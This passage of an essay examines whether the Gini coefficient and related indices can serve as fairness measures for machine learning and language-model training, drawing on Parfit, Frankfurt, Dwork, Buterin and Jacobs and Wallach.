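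Some researchers compute these measures without training on them. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, reports a generalised Gini function with halving weights to check how well a compromise serves the teachers jointly. The paper leaves open whether combining their preferences in this way is legitimate.

### Language models

Developers often train language models by having people compare two responses and making the preferred kind more likely. When people disagree, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences, which is the kind of question welfare functions are used to answer.

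*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function at an early stage, when deciding whose feedback to buy. Language models can imitate people's preferences cheaply, but they imitate some people less accurately than others. The method estimates these errors and uses a social welfare objective to divide a limited budget for human feedback. *APPA* (2026) trains a model on the preferences of several groups and reports the average and minimum scores across groups. Reporting both would expose levelling down, because making well-served groups worse off lowers the average without raising the minimum.

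*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) treats the rewards used in training as a resource to allocate. It tests adding and multiplying as ways to combine fairness with usefulness. Multiplying resembles taking the mean times 1 − G, where G is the Gini, but it doesn't automatically prevent levelling down. For example, if two people have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9, the mean times (1 − G)⁴ is 0.38. If both accuracies fell to 0.45, that score would rise to 0.45, even though both people would be worse off.

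The Gini has also been applied to values that don't belong to people. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of training language models to reason. It samples 16 answers to each problem and computes the Gini of the success rates across problems. The new method, MMPO, had a lower Gini than the established one, GRPO, although MMPO doesn't train on the Gini. The paper notes that a lower Gini indicates more even performance when the mean success rates are equal. Otherwise, a method's Gini can fall just because it solves more problems.

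*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a Gini term in the training loss. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break down a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The Gini term penalises uneven strength across a set of responses. Because uniformly weak responses also have a low Gini, the paper always reports the Gini alongside a measure of how strong the weakest responses are.

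The opposite of levelling down can also happen. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained four language models to match the opinions of different groups and tested how often each model's top answer was the group's most common one. Every group's match improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for every characteristic tested. Chance variation between questions could explain the increase for education and income, but not for politics, gender or marital status.

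Someone who trained only to narrow these gaps would reject an improvement for everyone if it widened them. Such an improvement could still lower the Gini, which measures gaps relative to the mean. If two groups' matches rose from 0.30 and 0.36 to 0.50 and 0.58, the gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.08, but the Gini would fall from 0.045 to 0.037. If they rose to 0.40 and 0.58 instead, the Gini would double to 0.09, but the mean times (1 − Gini) would still rise from 0.32 to 0.45.

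## Whether unequal outputs are unfair outputs

Training a model to lower its Gini makes sense only if a lower Gini is fairer. Anyone who treats a higher value as a sign of unfairness relies, knowingly or not, on four premises:

1. The output is a benefit, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.
2. Everyone in the comparison has an equal claim to that benefit.
3. It makes no difference who gets which share.
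4. The Gini coefficient gives each gap between people the right weight.

If all four are true, then of two models with the same average benefit, the one with the higher Gini is less fair. (Without the condition on the average, levelling down would count as an improvement.)

### Is the output a benefit?

A positive prediction may help or harm someone depending on whether it is correct. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy compare three uses of a classifier in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022). A firm picks applicants for job interviews, and every applicant is qualified enough to benefit from one. A bank grants loans, which help borrowers who can repay but harm those who default. A hospital predicts who will develop a deadly disease and offers those people a preventive treatment, which has severe side effects and no benefit for anyone who was never going to fall ill.

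The premise is true of the interviews, but not of the loans or the treatment. Suppose groups A and B have ten patients each, and six people in A and two in B would develop the disease. An accurate model would select those eight for treatment, giving treatment rates of 60% and 20% and a Gini of 0.25. Treating four people in each group would lower the Gini to 0, but two people in A would miss a treatment they need and two healthy people in B would suffer side effects without benefit. In a similar example from Weerts and colleagues, one group's higher risk comes from unjustly poor access to nutritious food, and equal treatment rates would add to that injustice.

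A benefit function that accounts for the true outcome can solve this problem, but comparing benefits between people remains difficult. Weerts and colleagues point out that an interview is arguably worth more to an unemployed person, and that an unnecessary treatment may do more harm to someone in poor health.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit has to stipulate that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is. His units therefore can't be sums of money, which usually do more for people who have less. He adds that differences in how well off people are may be imprecise in reality, not just in our estimates. If so, the difference between a Gini of 0.31 and one of 0.33 may mean nothing.

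### Who has a claim to what?

Parfit also sets desert and entitlement aside before he discusses equality. In his examples, nobody deserves to be better off than anyone else. He does this to avoid an objection from Robert Nozick, who held that most goods already belong to particular people, so nobody can judge a distribution without knowing how it came about. The Gini coefficient does not take this history into account, so it can measure unfairness only if people's claims are equal or the benefits already reflect their claims.

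For loans, the usual basis for a claim is the ability to repay, which works much like desert. On a formal view of equal opportunity, applicants with the same qualifications have the same claim, while on a substantive view it also matters whether they had a fair chance to become qualified. The two views may treat an applicant with a low income and poor schooling differently, but neither supports equal approval for everyone. Weerts and colleagues argue that even on a substantive view, a decision should not worsen someone's position, as a loan that ends in default does.

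Medical triage is meant to produce unequal waiting times, because patients' claims depend on need. If a patient with a heart attack waits two minutes and one with a sprained ankle waits 120, the Gini coefficient of their waiting times is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two people. Making both wait 61 minutes would lower it to 0.

Equal claims to exposure are more plausible in search ranking, at least among equally relevant results. If two shops match a search equally well but the same one always comes first, their rank-weighted exposures are 1 and 0.63, and the Gini is 0.11. Alternating their places lowers the Gini to 0 without making the results worse for the user, so a lower Gini is fairer in this case. This reasoning doesn't extend to every page in the index, because a spam page doesn't merit the same exposure as a relevant one.

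Even when people have equal claims, a Gini of 0 does not guarantee that they are treated fairly. Parfit distinguishes comparative justice, which depends on how others are treated, from non-comparative justice, which depends only on what a person is due. If a bank gives equally deserving customers half the credit they deserve, the Gini of that credit is 0, but the bank treats each customer unjustly.

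Timing can also make equal treatment look unequal. Suppose a bank gives every customer a limit of €1,000 for five years and €3,000 for the next five. If half its customers are in each stage, the Gini on any given day is 0.25, even though every customer gets the same limits over the ten years.

### Equality, sufficiency and priority

Even if claims are equal, inequality may not be what matters. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" that the important question is whether each person has enough. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), "enough" means a standard of reasonable contentment, which may vary with a person's aims and circumstances.

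This view can conflict with every index that obeys the transfer principle. Suppose people need a speech recogniser to be 90% accurate. One version is 90% accurate for three people and 70% for a fourth, with a Gini of 0.04. Another is 85% accurate for all four, with a Gini of 0. Both average 85%, but only the unequal version is accurate enough for anyone. Sufficiency therefore supports counting the people below the threshold instead of using an inequality index. The average shortfall from the threshold is an alternative, but it is five percentage points for both versions, so it does not distinguish between them.

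The 2016 paper finds critical problems in Frankfurt's original arguments. In *Why We All Care About Inequality (But Are Loath to Admit It)*, the economist Branko Milanovic also argues that it is inconsistent to care about poverty but not inequality. Frankfurt's view seems to permit too much. If €10,000 is enough credit for anyone, a bank could offer women €10,000 and otherwise identical men €20,000 without violating it.

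Parfit describes another alternative, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This priority depends on a person's absolute level, not their position relative to others. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe because of the altitude, not because other people are lower down.

The Gini's weights don't fit this view, because they depend on rank. In the mean times one minus the Gini, a person with a benefit of 2 has a weight of 1/16 if three others have 1 each. The weight rises to 7/16 if the others have 3 each, although that person's benefit is the same. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent fits much better, because it is based on a sum in which extra benefit counts for less the more a person already has. His index alone is not enough, since it doesn't change when everyone's benefit halves.

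In another of Parfit's examples, which outcome is better depends on how much priority the worse off get. The two halves of a world don't know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. With Atkinson's ε at 1, the unequal world is equivalent to everyone having 141, so it is slightly better. With ε at 2, it is equivalent to everyone having 133, so it is worse. Parfit says that the Priority View doesn't specify how much priority to give. The philosopher David McCarthy defends the view's central principle but argues that the view as a whole fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

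| What matters | What to compare | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | People with each other | The Gini or another inequality index |
| Desert | Each outcome with what the person deserves | Number and size of wrong decisions |
| Need | Each person's care with their need | Unmet need, weighted by urgency |
| Sufficiency | Each person's level with a threshold | Share of people below it |
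| Priority | Absolute levels, with more weight on low ones | Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent |

Egalitarians also disagree with each other. Those Parfit calls Telic Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, however it came about. Deontic Egalitarians think it is unjust only if someone acted wrongly in producing it, so they do not consider unavoidable inequality unjust.

The distinction between telic and deontic egalitarianism affects how to read the Gini of recommendation lists, which can't fall below 0.75 when there are only 50 places for 200 items. The ordinary Gini suits a telic egalitarian, who regrets all of the inequality, including the part that can't be avoided. The rescaled version, which is 0 when the Gini is as low as it can be, is closer to the deontic view.

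### Does it matter who gets the low scores?

Suppose a model gives 90 people a score of 0.8 and ten people a score of 0.2, where a higher score is better. The Gini coefficient is 0.073. Ten of the 100 people belong to a minority. If exactly one of them gets a low score, both the minority and the majority average 0.74. If the minority gets all ten low scores, it averages 0.2 and the majority averages 0.8, but the Gini is still 0.073. If scores were assigned at random, the chance of the minority getting all ten low scores would be about one in 17 trillion.

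Like any anonymous index, the Gini coefficient stays the same when people swap scores. Impartiality is a good reason for anonymity, since one person's low income should not count for less than another's because of who they are. But discrimination is a connection between who people are and what they get, and an anonymous index leaves out that connection. A defender can reasonably reply that group measures exist for this purpose, but then a low Gini can't by itself show that a model is fair.

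The same problem can arise without any demographic group. Suppose ten banks each refuse one of the same ten applicants. If each bank refuses a different person, everyone gets nine offers, but if all ten refuse the same person, that person can't borrow from any of them. An auditor who checks the banks one at a time would get a Gini of 0.1 for every bank in both cases. Computing the Gini on each person's total number of offers instead gives 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

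### Similar treatment or equal benefits?

Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, conflicts with anonymity because swapping two people's outcomes can violate its similarity condition. The condition's main advantage over the Gini is that it depends on who receives which outcome.

Speicher and colleagues raise two objections to the condition. First, a model that treats everyone alike satisfies it, so a court could satisfy it by releasing every defendant before trial, whatever they deserved. Second, if a model satisfies the condition, so does a model that reverses all its decisions. Reversing the decisions changes two defendants' chances of release from p and q to 1 − p and 1 − q, which leaves the gap the same size. A court that released only the defendants who would break the terms of their release could therefore count as fair.

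Their own solution builds merit into the benefit function, which assigns 0 to a wrongful detention, 1 to a correct decision and 2 to an undeserved release. The next table applies the Gini to these benefits. Half the defendants deserve release, and the distance between a deserving and an undeserving defendant is 1, so the similarity condition permits any difference in how the two are treated.

| Whom the court releases | Similarity condition | Gini of benefits |
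|---|---|---|
| Only the deserving | Satisfied | 0 |
| Everyone | Satisfied | 0.17 |
| Nobody | Satisfied | 0.50 |
| Only the undeserving | Satisfied | 0.50 |

The Gini correctly ranks the accurate court first, but it gives the same score to a court that releases nobody and a court that gets every case wrong. Benefits are 0 and 1 in the court that releases nobody, and 0 and 2 in the court that is always wrong. Because the Gini is scale invariant, doubling every benefit doesn't change the score.

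Dwork and colleagues had already answered part of the objection. They acknowledge that treating everyone alike satisfies their condition, but among the models that satisfy it, they choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a bank gains 2 by lending to Carla and loses 1 by lending to Dan, and the distance between them is 0.6, so their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.6. Under this condition, the bank does best by approving Carla for certain and Dan with a chance of 0.4, for an expected gain of 1.6. Approving both gives a gain of 1, and rejecting Carla while approving Dan with a chance of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.6.

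This works if good decisions serve the bank's interests, but the loss function may just reflect what the bank wants. Dwork and colleagues themselves mention an advertiser who wants to reach people with low credit. A lender that profits from late fees might prefer the flipped rule, which the condition would also permit. So Speicher and colleagues are right that the condition is not a sufficient measure of fairness, though it can still be a useful limit on what a model may do.

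*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives another reason for wanting something more, noting that the condition compares only similar people, whereas the Gini compares everyone.

The merit-based benefit has its own problems. It assumes that the recorded label shows what a person deserves, which can be badly wrong if the labels are biased. It can also penalise a bank for events after its decision. Suppose ten applicants look identical, and seven of them will repay. If the bank approves all ten, it treats identical people identically and so satisfies the similarity condition. Yet the seven who repay have a benefit of 1 and the three who don't have a benefit of 2, so the Gini is 0.16, entirely because of differences that the bank couldn't detect.

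An auditor who replaces a similarity measure with a merit label still has to defend a moral judgement about what people are due. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes similarity as essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. It makes the same point about a person's "quality", which some fairness methods assume they can measure directly.

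### Does the Gini weigh the gaps correctly?

One moral view that supports the Gini's weights is that inequality is wrong because it leaves some people behind others. On this view, a person's deprivation can be measured as the amount by which others are ahead of them, averaged over the whole group, with anyone who isn't ahead counted as zero. With benefits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the deprivations are 1.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their average is 0.625, and dividing this by the mean benefit of 2.5 gives the Gini coefficient, 0.25.

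*Gini, deprivation and complaints* (Cowell, 2006) connects this idea to the philosopher Larry Temkin's analysis of inequality through the complaints individuals have about a distribution. If each complaint is proportional to the gap, and inequality is the sum of the complaints, the Gini is a natural measure.

People who accept this starting point may still disagree about how to combine complaints. If four people receive benefits of 1, 5, 5 and 5, one person has a deprivation of 3; if they receive 3, 3, 3 and 7, three people have a deprivation of 1 each. The Gini is the same in both cases, but many people would consider one large complaint worse than three small ones. Davies (2016), in *The Gini Coefficient and Personal Inequality Measurement*, also points out that every gap is one person's deprivation and another's advantage. Total deprivation therefore equals total advantage, so the Gini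 doesn't show whether the problem is that some people are behind or that others are ahead.

That ambiguity is central to *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* by Vitalik Buterin (2021), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He argues that the Gini merges two different problems: suffering from a lack of resources and the concentration of power. He imagines two dystopias. In one, half the people share everything equally and the rest have nothing. In the other, one person has half of everything and the rest share the other half equally. The next table gives several measures for both dystopias with a population of 1,000.

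| Measure | Half have nothing | One person has half |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Mean log deviation | Infinite | 0.685 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.002 | 0.250 |
| Fewest people who hold more than half | 251 | 2 |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares of the total, and economists use it to measure concentration in industries. Buterin recommends using it to measure concentration and using an index equal to the mean log deviation to measure how much people lack.

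The same distinction applies to a platform that distributes attention. If half of its authors have no readers, it could show more of their work. But giving everyone else a few views would hardly reduce the influence of an author who has half of all the readers, and the worry in that case is that one person has too much influence. In Buterin's data on countries, the two problems tend to occur together, but far from always, with a correlation of −0.62 between the income share of the bottom 20% and that of the top 1%.

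He also points out that people in online communities differ in how much they want to take part. Suppose 100 active authors have 100 views each, and another 900 people opened accounts out of curiosity and never posted. The Gini coefficient is 0 among the active authors and 0.9 across all accounts, while the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 0.01 in both cases. Under the four premises, the 900 have no claim to an audience because they never sought one.

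Counting accounts instead of people can also make a platform look more equal than it is. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, by Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, shows that fake identities can distort inequality measures. If two people have 8 and 2 units, the Gini is 0.3. If the richer one splits the 8 units evenly across four accounts, every account has 2 and the Gini falls to 0. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index also falls, from 0.68 to 0.20, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

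Francisco Ferreira defends the Gini against similar criticism in the World Bank's *In defense of the Gini Coefficient*. He argues that expecting one index to capture everything about inequality is like rejecting the Celsius scale because it doesn't show how climate change affects rainfall. He concedes that the Gini is rather insensitive to very large gaps at the top, but he values its consistency with the Lorenz curve and recommends using it with other indices.

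That is a good defence of publishing the Gini, but not of using it alone to decide which model is fairer. Buterin's distinction is sound, and his proposed measures also obey the transfer principle, except for the count of people who hold more than half. But they have practical faults. The mean log deviation is infinite whenever anyone has nothing, so it can't compare two platforms that each leave some authors without readers. The share of authors with no readers would work better for that comparison. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index halves when a population is combined with an identical one, which may be right for measuring power but makes platforms of different sizes hard to compare.

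### Validating a fairness measure

Researchers cannot observe unfairness directly, so they have to infer it from things they can record. Jacobs and Wallach recommend the methods that social scientists use for other such concepts, including socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. They ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results for similar inputs, and whether it is valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to. They divide validity into seven aspects. The next table applies their framework to a Gini of benefits.

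| Aspect | What to ask about the Gini |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the value stable if the model and the people's situation haven't changed? |
| Face validity | Do the models with the highest values look unfair to people who know them? |
| Content validity | Do the benefits include what matters for this kind of fairness, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the Gini broadly agree with measures that researchers have already validated? |
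| Discriminant validity | Does it respond to something else, such as how many people the model accepts? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include, such as successful appeals? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fall when a known source of unfair treatment disappears? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when organisations act on it? |

Some uses of the Gini fail these tests. For yes-or-no loan decisions, the Gini of approvals equals the refusal rate, so it lacks discriminant validity. It also lacks hypothesis validity, because it doesn't change if a bank stops discriminating against a minority but makes the same number of loans.

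Agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring because the measures may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of two risk scores for criminal defendants, which may agree because both treat arrests as a record of crimes, although some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to one. Similarly, the Gini and the Theil index may agree about two models because an auditor computed both from the same flawed benefit values.

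The reliability of a Gini coefficient has to be checked separately. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that gave an experienced teacher in New York 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A Gini based on a few errors per group could similarly swing widely between tests of the same face recognition system.

The consequences of using a measure also matter, because people adapt to it. Schools that depend on teacher scores have taught to the test. A platform under pressure to lower its Gini coefficient of exposure could remove unseen items from its catalogue, which would reduce the coefficient without giving any creator more attention.

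Howard and colleagues' criteria for choosing GARBE for face recognition cover only a little of this. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) covers more of it for a measure of gender bias in search rankings. It takes its definition from social psychology, tests the measure's reliability in experiments and compares it with other fairness measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on the same framework to examine language models as judges.

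Validation can't settle what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas, including the one between individual and group fairness, are really about values, and that presenting them as mathematics makes them less accessible to the people affected. They ask researchers to state which understanding of fairness a measure represents. A bank that uses the Gini could publish a sentence such as "everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan" with the benefit values. A rejected applicant could then dispute the principle as well as the calculation.
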